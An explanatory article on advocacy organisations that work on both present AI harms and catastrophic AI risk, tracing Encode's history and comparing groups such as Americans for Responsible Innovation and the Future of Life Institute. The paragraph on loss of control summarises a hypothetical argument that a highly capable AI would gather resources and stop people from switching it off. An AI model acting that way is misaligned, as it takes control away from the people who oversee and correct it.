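# Advocacy organizations that work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk

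## The two agendas and what it means to work on both

Most advocacy organizations that work on artificial intelligence (AI) specialize. Some campaign against harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased lending decisions, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that hurt children. Others try to prevent catastrophes that more capable systems may cause, including human extinction. A few organizations do both. The best known is Encode, which a 15-year-old founded in 2020. Since 2024, these groups have taken part in several of the larger fights over AI law in US states and in Congress.

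Working on both is somewhat unusual. The two kinds of work developed in research communities with different conferences and different ideas about what counts as evidence, and by 2023 members of those communities were attacking each other in public.

### What each agenda covers

The AI ethics agenda covers harms that AI systems already cause. These include discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and loss of recourse, which leaves people harmed by an automated decision with no practical way to contest it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds concerns about privacy, intellectual property, AI's energy use and misinformation spread through deepfakes.

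In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) gives the example of women who are refused credit card limits that a man with identical qualifications would get. This can happen without anyone intending it, often because the model learned from biased records, and the applicant may never find out. An outsider with access to the system can still test for the bias today by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

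The catastrophic-risk agenda is work to prevent very large harms from advanced AI. One worry is misuse that kills many people. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cite research from 2022 in which a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs turned out to be able to generate novel biochemical weapons instead. (The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks.)

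The other worry, loss of human control, rests more on argument than on incidents. Häggström lays out the usual argument. Machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, perhaps fairly soon. Unless developers take great care, such a machine may end up with goals that differ from human ones. Almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help it reach the goal. Häggström grants that nobody has proven the claim about goals, but thinks the support for it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish. Campaigns on this agenda mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which lawmakers often define by the computing power used to train them.

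Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety, the research field behind the catastrophic-risk agenda, has mostly tried to anticipate risks from capabilities AI systems may develop.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says that both fields took their present form from the mid-2010s, as organizations began adopting AI systems. AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society and gained momentum once working systems began to cause documented harms. Its researchers meet at two conferences that date from 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Outside universities, the field includes institutes and watchdogs such as the Distributed AI Research Institute in the United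 States and AlgorithmWatch in Europe.

AI safety began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and with the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, and its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. Much of the field's work comes from AI companies' laboratories and from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. The field also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. The movement's donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risk. Critics said these ties made AI safety homogeneous and led it to overlook AI's effects on society. Bo and colleagues report that the field has broadened in response to include more work on governance and on how whole systems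 fail.

### How the quarrel became public

The hostility between the two fields predates the headlines about it. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to AI safety, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were nearly synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

The split became visible to the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and within days four of that paper's authors objected to the letter.

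Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out. They named harms that, in their view, the letter left out: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold builders responsible for what their products produce. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

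The charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is a little too strong. It mentions AI-generated propaganda and lost jobs, and it calls for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But it treats nearly all of this as a future concern, and it does not mention discrimination. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about bias and discrimination, that it had supported the European Union's AI Act, and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive challenges."

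Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and critics thought this made matters worse. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that executives who really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone ought to shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial published that June, argued that doomsday talk spurs nations to compete over AI, which benefits technology firms, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

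Critics on the ethics side argue that the catastrophic scenarios rest on thin evidence, that the people who promote them come from a narrow and comfortable slice of society, and that warnings about catastrophe serve AI companies. They also argue that these warnings draw attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now (the distraction argument). The suspicion about motives has lasted. In October 2026, Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power.

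The catastrophic-risk side complains mainly that its critics do not engage. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists its members' grievances. They say that ethicists answer arguments with insults ("fetish", "pseudo-religious") and dismiss fast progress in AI. They add that nobody has a method for making sure an AI system's goals fit with human ones, and that if the danger is real, fixing only today's algorithms amounts to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) similarly objects to critics who want to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

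Häggström, who acknowledges leaning toward AI safety, expected to find both sides equally to blame but concluded that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. That may be right, but such calls are a poor measure of contempt. Bristow and colleagues also record safety advocates who dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue", and ethics researchers whose careers suffered because they raised such harms. Money plays some part in the divide, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns that it would be simplistic to explain it by financial interest and competitive drive alone.

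### Why two camps is a caricature

Bristow and colleagues call the division between the two agendas a "false binary". They first argue that its terms are misleading, because "short-term" harms such as bias will be around for the foreseeable future and "long-term" dangers may arrive within a decade. They add that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it singles out. Häggström, who is on the other side of the supposed divide, also wants to drop the near-term and long-term labels, because many experts now expect the critical breakthroughs within years.

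The debate also has more than two camps. People disagree about whether to publish powerful models openly, whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology, and their answers don't divide them neatly into two groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several within the technology industry alone. Some people fit neither stereotype. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), for example, took catastrophic scenarios seriously and also argued for talking about present harms.

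The two agendas overlap widely on policy. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) listed measures that each side could want for its own reasons. These include a public system for tracking AI incidents, clear rules on who pays when AI causes damage, and third-party audits of whether AI developers follow their own safety rules or those set by law.

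The disagreement is still real. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to different views on probability. One side thinks it will eventually be possible to build uncontrollable AI agents, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also find a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and prioritizing those who already carry the heaviest burdens. An organization that works on both agendas has to work with allies, and perhaps staff, who disagree on these points.

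### How to recognize a dual-agenda group

The harms fall roughly into two groups, even though the people who worry about them do not. A woman's lower credit limit and an engineered pandemic are different problems, so it makes sense to classify organizations by the harms they work on rather than the conferences they attend. A dual-agenda group is an organization whose own programme covers both agendas; signing joint letters is not enough.

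Much of the evidence is in legislative records, so some terms need explaining. A state bill in the United States normally becomes law when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which means it formally backs the bill and helps the legislator who wrote it negotiate the text. Congress can pass a federal law or provision that blocks or overrides state laws on a subject, which is called preemption.

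An outsider can check four things:

- Bills. The group has sponsored, testified for or formally supported legislation against each kind of harm, in its own name.
- Staff or money. Somebody on the payroll, or an identifiable part of the budget, goes to each agenda.
- Public positions. The group has said specific things about both kinds of harm, specific enough that somebody could disagree with them.
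- Time. The work on both has lasted for more than one legislative session.

Legislative records are the strongest evidence, since lawmakers' staff often list a bill's supporters by name. US nonprofits also file annual tax returns, but these usually appear late and show spending only in broad categories. A group's own website is the easiest evidence to find but the weakest. The tests measure only what a group does, so it can pass all of them without having changed a single vote.

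Because of the overlap that Arnold and Toner describe, groups can support the same bill for different reasons. A civil rights group may back an audit requirement to catch discrimination, while a catastrophic-risk group may back the same clause to catch a model that helps with bioweapons. Support for such a bill therefore shows little about which agenda a group is pursuing unless one also reads the group's stated reasons.

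Several kinds of organization resemble dual-agenda groups but don't qualify. One is a single-issue group that joins one coalition outside its usual field, such as a children's charity that endorses a campaign for frontier model rules and then returns to children's issues.

Signing one letter is even weaker evidence that an organization works on both agendas. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes, has five principles that range from being able to shut AI systems down to defending children from manipulative ones. More than 40 organizations endorsed both agendas by signing it, which takes little time. Signing a coalition letter, in which many organizations publicly make one demand of lawmakers, is similarly weak evidence.

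Some groups mention the other agenda only when they describe themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of people who invoke the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities or methods. Such mentions can also be honest. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) affirms that the organization takes long-term risks seriously but openly states that its work concerns the present and the near future, which makes it a group with one agenda. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's assurances about present harms in 2023 did not by themselves show that it worked on them. Better evidence is its work with Florida state agencies, announced in March 2026, on a reporting form for AI harms and on training for crisis counselors.

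Prairie Tech Watch, an invented state group with six employees and a budget of $800,000, is a borderline case. Over four years it has backed three bills on companion chatbots and one on deepfakes. In 2025 it signed a coalition letter against federal preemption. In 2026 its policy director testified for a bill that would make frontier developers publish plans for preventing mass-casualty misuse. A one-year grant of $60,000 now funds a half-time researcher to study that subject. On its website, the group promises to protect families from AI "today and tomorrow".

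Prairie Tech Watch is not yet a dual-agenda group. Its slogan doesn't count as work on catastrophic risk, and neither does the letter, which it would have had reason to sign anyway because preemption threatened its own chatbot laws. The testimony does count, because the group gave it in its own name on a bill whose only purpose was to prevent catastrophe. The researcher also counts, though $60,000 is less than a tenth of the budget. But the group has worked on catastrophic risk for only one session, and the researcher's post ends when the grant runs out. It would become a dual-agenda group if it kept the researcher on with its own money and supported another frontier model bill the next year.

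## How campaign groups came to work on both agendas

Encode began as a campaign against biased algorithms and took up catastrophic risk about three years later. Other groups that arguably work on both agendas started with economic justice, child protection or catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, is unusual because it planned to cover both from the start.

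### The campaign against Proposition 25

In 2018 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 to end cash bail, which keeps people in jail before trial unless they can pay for their release. Judges would instead consult software that scored each defendant's risk of fleeing or reoffending. The bail industry spent millions to force a referendum, so the law went before voters in November 2020 as Proposition 25. It would have taken effect if a majority had voted "yes".

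Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old student in San Jose, came across the measure that summer. According to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, she had read a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found similar software labelled Black people as likely future offenders at nearly twice the rate of white people. Revanur and 15 other teenagers wrote op-eds, organized phone banks and held events under the name Encode Justice.

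The "no" side won 56% of the vote, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*. Encode Justice wrote on its older website that it had helped defeat the measure in coalition with other California groups.

The joint statement that Human Rights Watch published as *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020) lists 23 coalition members, including Encode Justice. The coalition objected to biased software. It also objected that judges could hold people without bail in nearly all felony cases, and that the money for running the scoring system would go to courts and probation departments. Judges could also adjust a tool's scoring scale so that more people stayed in jail.

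It is harder to show that Encode Justice helped to defeat the measure. A CalMatters report that Local News Matters carried after the vote describes many opponents, including police groups and bail companies fighting for survival. The American Civil Liberties Union's Southern California branch also opposed the measure, while its northern counterparts stayed neutral. Supporters had outspent opponents by $15 million to $8 million, and they blamed their loss partly on confusing ballot language, a low place on the ballot and a year of controversy over the algorithms. The students had campaigned on the algorithms, but other activists were making the same argument. KPFA's *Reform groups and prison abolitionists diverge on California's Prop 25* describes a "No on 25" campaign, separate from the bail industry's, that Color of Change and other groups supported. A few months' work by 16 teenagers probably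 explains very little of such a wide margin.

### Surveillance and the student chapters

Revanur told Mic that the campaign had convinced her the problem extended beyond criminal justice to health care, voting and employment. About a year after its founding, the group had 250 members in more than 35 states and 25 countries, and 12 of its 15 executives were still in high school. The group wrote on its homepage, "Algorithms are being used as tools of oppression".

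One of those executives, Damilola Awofisayo, joined after facial recognition software at a summer camp matched her name with someone else's picture, and she missed the first week of the programme as a result. The group's next campaign, Stand Up to Surveillance, called for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition, because members thought that even a system that recognized everybody perfectly would violate people's rights. Revanur said such algorithms were dangerous whether or not they were accurate.

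Encode Justice later claimed to have contributed to local ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans, Seattle and elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive lists Minneapolis and New Orleans among the cities that limited government use of facial recognition, and reports that King County, which contains Seattle, banned its own agencies from using it. But there is no independent evidence that the students contributed. In Minneapolis, the ACLU of Minnesota and a local coalition released a letter from 18 organizations supporting the ban, but they named only some of the signers, and Encode Justice was not among those named. Teenagers who phone a council office leave few records, so the claim may well be true despite the lack of evidence.

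The Hindu reported that Encode Justice had close to 900 active members in 30 countries by late 2023, all of them in high school or college. The digital rights group EFF included Encode Justice chapters in its network of allied local groups. Encode Justice itself said it had more than 50 autonomous chapters and that its workshops had reached over 20,000 students.

### Revanur's change of mind

Revanur gave her fullest account of the turn to catastrophic risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Qureshi (2026) conducted the interview in late May 2026.

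Revanur said that in 2020 she expected society to give AI more and more authority, with criminal justice as the first example. She feared then that people would overestimate AI and defer to biased or unreliable systems because doing so was efficient. Friends who worried about more powerful AI couldn't persuade her, because she doubted that AI would ever become so capable.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at university. Using language models every day persuaded her, as arguments had not, that she had been wrong about how capable they could become. She said it now frightens her more that society is "greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities".

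In both fears, people hand important decisions to machines they have misjudged. In the first, harm follows because the machine is worse than they think, and in the second because it is much more capable than they have prepared for. This may be why Revanur could change her mind without starting a new organization. The remedies differ, though. A city can test a bail algorithm for bias or stop using it, but rules against loss of control have to bind the developer, preferably before anyone uses the system.

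Revanur was recalling events from more than three years earlier, for an audience that takes catastrophic risk seriously, so her account needs checking against older documents. They support most of it. Mic's early profile contains nothing about AI escaping human control. By autumn 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Encode Justice had joined the Future of Life Institute in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to congressional leaders that covered both agendas. The founding story on the group's older website fits her account less well, because it lists "potential catastrophic risk" among the problems the students decided to take on after the 2020 vote, when Revanur says she was still dismissing it.

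The letter asked Congress for a federal licensing system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check systems for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as for loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was fair and safe and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The two groups rejected what they called "the false choice" between documented harms and future ones. They proposed that the same government office handle both, which is a more practical answer to the distraction argument than saying that both matter.

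### AI 2030

*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), released in May 2024, is the group's most complete statement of the two agendas. It sets out 22 demands for world leaders to meet by 2030. Five people aged 19 to 22 wrote it.

Several demands resembled those an AI ethics institute might make. Under these demands, governments would have to require public impact assessments of AI systems that affect people's rights, and independent audits that measure fairness by race, gender and income. People whose rights a system had violated would be able to go to court or complain to a public agency. Companies would have to label AI-generated content and limit the spread of sexual deepfakes. Other demands included a global fund for retraining workers and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

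The catastrophic-risk demands were at least as ambitious. Revanur and colleagues wanted a global authority that would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. A publicly funded research institute like the physics laboratory CERN would work on making models fair as well as controllable. National governments would track the training of large models, require evaluations of the most advanced systems and make negligent developers liable.

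The signatories came from both camps. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists well known for warning about loss of control, and Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The most surprising signatory was Margaret Mitchell, who a year earlier had objected to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter because it neglected the harms AI was already doing. Her signature suggests that some critics of the pause letter would support action on catastrophic risk when the same document also proposed specific remedies for present harms, though it doesn't show that the disagreement was over.

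Revanur told Semafor in June 2024 that the agenda was "a to-do list for us by 2030", so it is useful for judging what Encode did next.

### Deepfakes and chatbots

The demand on deepfakes led to the clearest result. In December 2024, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter asking House leaders to pass two bills that the Senate had already approved. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required online platforms to remove them after a complaint. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Axios' *Tech groups back bills to fight harmful AI imagery* (2024) counted 27 groups behind the letter, while Encode said there were more than 30. The two organizers also started an online petition.

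President Trump later signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode lists among its wins. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a list of 90 supporters, confirms that Encode Justice and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the bill. The list also includes Meta, Google, the National Organization for Women, the Heritage Foundation's political arm and the National Hockey League. Because the bill had so many supporters, outsiders can't tell how much difference Encode made, though the letter may have led the House to act sooner.

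Encode also took up chatbots in late 2024, after a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. His mother alleged that a chatbot made by Character.AI had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Encode called for more transparency in systems aimed at young users, for companies to put users' safety first, and for investment in prevention. These requests were much vaguer than its position on deepfakes.

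Encode says that in the same months it helped develop a section of the annual US defence law that keeps the final decision to use nuclear weapons with humans. So by the end of 2024 it had worked on both sexual images in schools and nuclear command within one session of Congress.

### From student movement to professional lobby

Encode's description of itself changed quickly in its press releases from those months. In its statement on Setzer's death, it called itself "the world's first and largest youth movement for safe and responsible artificial intelligence", with 1,300 young members. In the December letter on deepfakes, it was "a youth-led organization". When the nuclear provision became law later that month, Encode no longer described itself as a youth movement. It called itself a leading voice in "responsible AI development and national security" and said its policies would promote American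 technological leadership.

Encode Justice dropped "Justice" from its name gradually. Its older website explained the name as a philosophy of building justice and safety into technology, and described the mission as "to encode, not end code". In late 2024 the group's releases used both "Encode" and "Encode Justice". California legislative staff still wrote "Encode Justice" in 2025, while the group's federal lobbying filings use "Encode AI Corporation". The shorter name suits a group that also needs Republican votes, which may be why it changed, but that is a guess.

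By August 2026, Encode described itself as "a small advocacy team shaping history's most important transition". It warned on its website that AI can enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty and escape human control.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode moved away from student volunteers partly because it was hard to turn their work into political results. Encode could get many people to phone a member of Congress or turn out in a particular state, but organizing unpaid high school and college students took more effort than the results justified.

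Her second reason was that she didn't think anyone could credibly claim to be the voice of the people, because people's views on AI vary widely and are often half-formed. She preferred to bring in groups that already had a position and let them speak for themselves, such as mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. This view is quite a change from *AI 2030*, which described Encode Justice's thousand members as representing "millions of young people across the globe", and it is easier to defend.

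Qureshi suggested that public anger about AI might now favour a mass movement. Revanur's experience does not quite rule this out, because Encode ran its student network mostly before AI became a prominent political issue. A volunteer network that achieved little in 2022 might do better in 2026. But Encode's professional approach gives it access that protesters rarely get. As a bill sponsor in California, it could sit in on negotiations over the text, and its staff now try to influence how state offices enforce the laws Encode helped to pass.

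Encode's staff also changed. In March 2026 it still listed two students as directors of public education and international affairs, but by July neither was on the staff page. The new staff were a senior lawyer who had worked at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, a policy adviser who had run a criminal justice council's task force on AI, and an operations associate. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a page that tracks federal lobbying disclosures, lists an outside lobbying firm and $90,000 across three filings, which is a modest sum, though few student movements hire lobbyists.

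Now that Encode works through partners, its choice of which present harms to work on probably depends more on what they ask for. When Encode had its own members, they could put facial recognition on the agenda because it had misidentified one of them. In describing the coalition against federal preemption, Revanur named conservatives concerned with the family, bereaved mothers, singers and actors. They have strong reasons to care about companion chatbots and voice cloning, but few of them would come to Encode with a bill about bail algorithms.

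Encode does not support everything its partners ask for. Revanur said that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, considers how each child-safety bill a partner wants it to back would affect free speech. She added that the partners trust Encode enough to discuss objections to particular lines of a bill.

### Does Encode still work on both?

Most of the eight recent wins Encode listed as of August 2026 concern catastrophic risk. Three are state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois. Two others are the nuclear provision and a request in a Senate report that the Pentagon's research agency prioritize making AI reliable and understandable. The defeat of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws helps both agendas. Encode also takes credit for improving the terms of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act is squarely about a harm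 AI does now. The list has nothing on discrimination, policing or facial recognition.

A list of wins would omit a failed campaign on, for example, algorithmic hiring. Staff biographies provide more evidence. Calvin and the new senior lawyer, Brian McGrail, both came from the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Calvin and another policy adviser have backgrounds in biosecurity. The director of California policy was previously the main legislative aide on SB 53, the state's frontier model law. Adam Billen, one of two executive directors, is the clearest example of someone working on both agendas, since his biography includes the deepfake law and the protection of children from AI companions. Jesse Rothman came from the criminal justice task force and could have strengthened the older side of the programme, but Encode hired him to manage coalitions for AI safety legislation.

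Encode still passes the four tests for a dual-agenda group:

- Bills. It supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act and sponsored SB 53, both in its own name.
- Staff or money. Billen's work covers both agendas, though most of his colleagues' biographies point to catastrophic risk.
- Public positions. *AI 2030* is specific about both, and the joint letter on deepfakes asked for particular bills.
- Time. The work on present harms goes back to 2020, and the catastrophic-risk work to 2023.

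However, the evidence of work on present harms is getting old, since *AI 2030* and the main push on deepfakes both date from 2024. In the May 2026 interview, Revanur said that partners bring child-safety bills to Encode, while she described the frontier laws as its own projects. She also said that Encode looks for political candidates who will be champions on catastrophic risk and have ambitious plans on job loss and child safety, a combination she had found rare.

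So Encode has mostly moved from AI ethics to catastrophic risk. The move is larger than the tests suggest, because its work on present harms has changed as well. It now focuses on sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children, rather than the discrimination and surveillance its founders organized against. Little remains of its 2020 work against biased risk scores. *AI 2030* demanded fairness audits, and these remain a goal, but there is no comparable push for them in Encode's record since then.

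One reason may be tactical. Revanur said that a very effective method has been to take something a couple of AI laboratories already do voluntarily and make it law for the whole industry. The method suits frontier model rules, since some leading laboratories were already publishing safety plans. It helps less against a landlord or police department that has no such practice to copy.

### Other routes to both agendas

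The table applies the same tests to Encode and five other groups. "Not shown" means that the evidence below does not settle the point.

| Group | Started from | Bills on both | Staff or money on both | Specific positions on both | More than one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Algorithmic bias | Yes | Yes, unevenly | Yes | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Both agendas | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
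| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Not shown | Yes, recently | Yes | Not yet |
| Common Sense Media | Child protection | Yes | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Economic Security California Action | Economic justice | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Center for Humane Technology | Design of consumer technology | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the best claim after Encode to working on both agendas, and its current programme is arguably more balanced than Encode's. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 to work on "current harms, national security concerns, and emerging risks". The two camps were already quarrelling publicly by then. Because the organization was new, its founders had no earlier mission to revise and no student members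 to persuade.

Americans for Responsible Innovation continued to work on present harms after the deepfake campaign. In June 2026 its researcher Maloney (2026) argued in *Growing Up With Chatbots* for national benchmarks on how safe chatbots are for minors. The same month the group published a guide to data centres for local campaigners and lawmakers. In August it released a blueprint for federal oversight of frontier AI, which appears in its *Research* list.

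Americans for Responsible Innovation has taken positions on catastrophic risk that other supporters of regulation might well reject. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California's law requires companies to publish commitments but sets no minimum for them, so a developer could announce that it does almost nothing about a risk, or drop a promise by posting a new policy. The group pointed to New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safety protections, and to bills in Illinois and Michigan that included third-party audits. The "partly" in the table reflects a gap in this evidence. The Senate's list proves the group's formal support for a law against a present harm, but its work on frontier AI consists mainly of policy papers and recommendations. For example, its *Our Priorities* recommends legal protection for employees who report dangers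 at frontier developers.

Unlike Encode, the Future of Life Institute began with catastrophic risk. Its best-known campaigns are the 2023 pause letter and a later statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the pause letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The institute has since looked for a wider range of allies. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organizations that wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

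The joint licensing letter of 2023 is better evidence of work on both agendas than coalition membership is, because it proposed specific checks for discrimination. The institute's work with Florida agencies is stronger evidence still, but it is less than a year old. If the institute continues that work for another year and, in its own name, backs a bill against a present harm, it will qualify as working on both agendas. Crisis counselors in Florida get the same training whatever the institute's motive, which may be to win allies for its older cause.

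Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, came to AI through child protection. In 2025 it sponsored AB 1064, a California bill on AI products for children. According to the group's announcement, the bill would have created a standards board, required risk assessments and prohibited manipulative chatbots. Common Sense Media also supported SB 53, citing that bill's protection for whistleblowers, but did not sponsor it. The sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

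Common Sense Media passes the test on bills, where formal support is enough, but falls short on staff and money. It has expertise, having hired Bruce Reed, who led President Biden's executive order on AI and negotiated voluntary commitments from frontier laboratories. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Reed's job is to lead an institute for young people's safety. The group's published ratings cover consumer products, with ChatGPT-5 rated "high risk" and Grok "unacceptable risk". Its legislative effort in March 2026 was again a chatbot bill, which it endorsed in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). It has critics even in child safety, its main field. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other online safety groups found the protections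 too weak in a measure that Common Sense Media proposed jointly with OpenAI.

Common Sense Media signed a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations sent to the Senate that September. The letter described the most advanced AI systems as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. This is a striking letter for a children's media group to sign, but it is only one signature. For now, Common Sense Media is a child protection group that reliably supports other people's bills on frontier AI.

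Economic Security California Action is harder to classify. Its interest in frontier AI grew out of its parent organization's campaign to build economic power for all Americans. When the state Senate passed SB 1047, the later-vetoed forerunner of SB 53, Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the bill's safety tests for the largest models. It wrote as much about CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford their own, and about the hope that AI would serve the public as well as a few powerful companies.

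The group sponsored two frontier model bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, partly for economic reasons. That is a serious commitment to the catastrophic-risk agenda, and it shows that a group can support such bills without starting from a fear of extinction. A public computing cluster is not enough to count as work on AI ethics, because it does not protect anyone from a system that discriminates or spies on them. An economic justice group could easily qualify by fighting software that sets rents or wages unfairly, but this group's record on the two bills does not show whether it does so.

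Of the six groups, the evidence is weakest for the Center for Humane Technology, which is known for criticizing addictive social media. It is listed as an endorser of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but that is not enough to pass any of the tests. It did not sign the September letter to the Senate, but that does not show whether it works on both agendas.

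## Bodies that bring the two camps together

A convening body covers both agendas through its members, whereas Encode works on both because its own leaders chose to. The convening body gives people from different camps a place to meet and sometimes a document to sign. People in AI policy call it a multi-stakeholder body if the forum is permanent and its members come from several sectors or camps.

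The difference matters most when a bill comes up. Encode could sponsor SB 53 as soon as its leaders agreed to. At the end of 2025, the board of the Partnership on AI included people from Meta, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and such a body would probably lose members if it endorsed a bill that some of them opposed. US tax law also stops charities from making lobbying a substantial part of their work. So convening bodies mostly hold conferences and publish guidelines and statements of principle that all the participants can accept.

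Bringing both camps to the same event is easier than combining their work. A conference can hold one session on biased lending and another on superintelligence without anyone attending both. A body combines the two camps' work only when the same paper, working group or rule covers both kinds of harm.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) includes both camps in its name. The CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian network, traces the association's origin to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. International cooperation then lost momentum, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Stuart Russell set out to give civil society a worldwide voice on AI. The association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organizations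 from industry, universities, civil society and policy, including Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

Russell is the association's president, and a Council develops its policies and guides its work on community, research, policy and education. Several members of its Community Committee come from the ethics side, including Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the pause letter in 2023, is also a member.

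CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. This is an AI ethics concern because people can hardly contest a decision if they don't know software made it.

The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The programme had special tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment. Of these, only disinformation is mainly a present harm. The speakers were more mixed, with Mitchell and AI Now Institute co-founder Kate Crawford appearing alongside Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action that recommended binding safety standards, global cooperation and more public money for research.

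*IASEAI '25* (2025), a participant's account from the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, found that the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". The complaint was mainly about the absence of people who oppose regulation, and only indirectly about the balance between safety and ethics. But it identifies a real limit, since bringing together two groups that both want rules does not by itself persuade people who don't.

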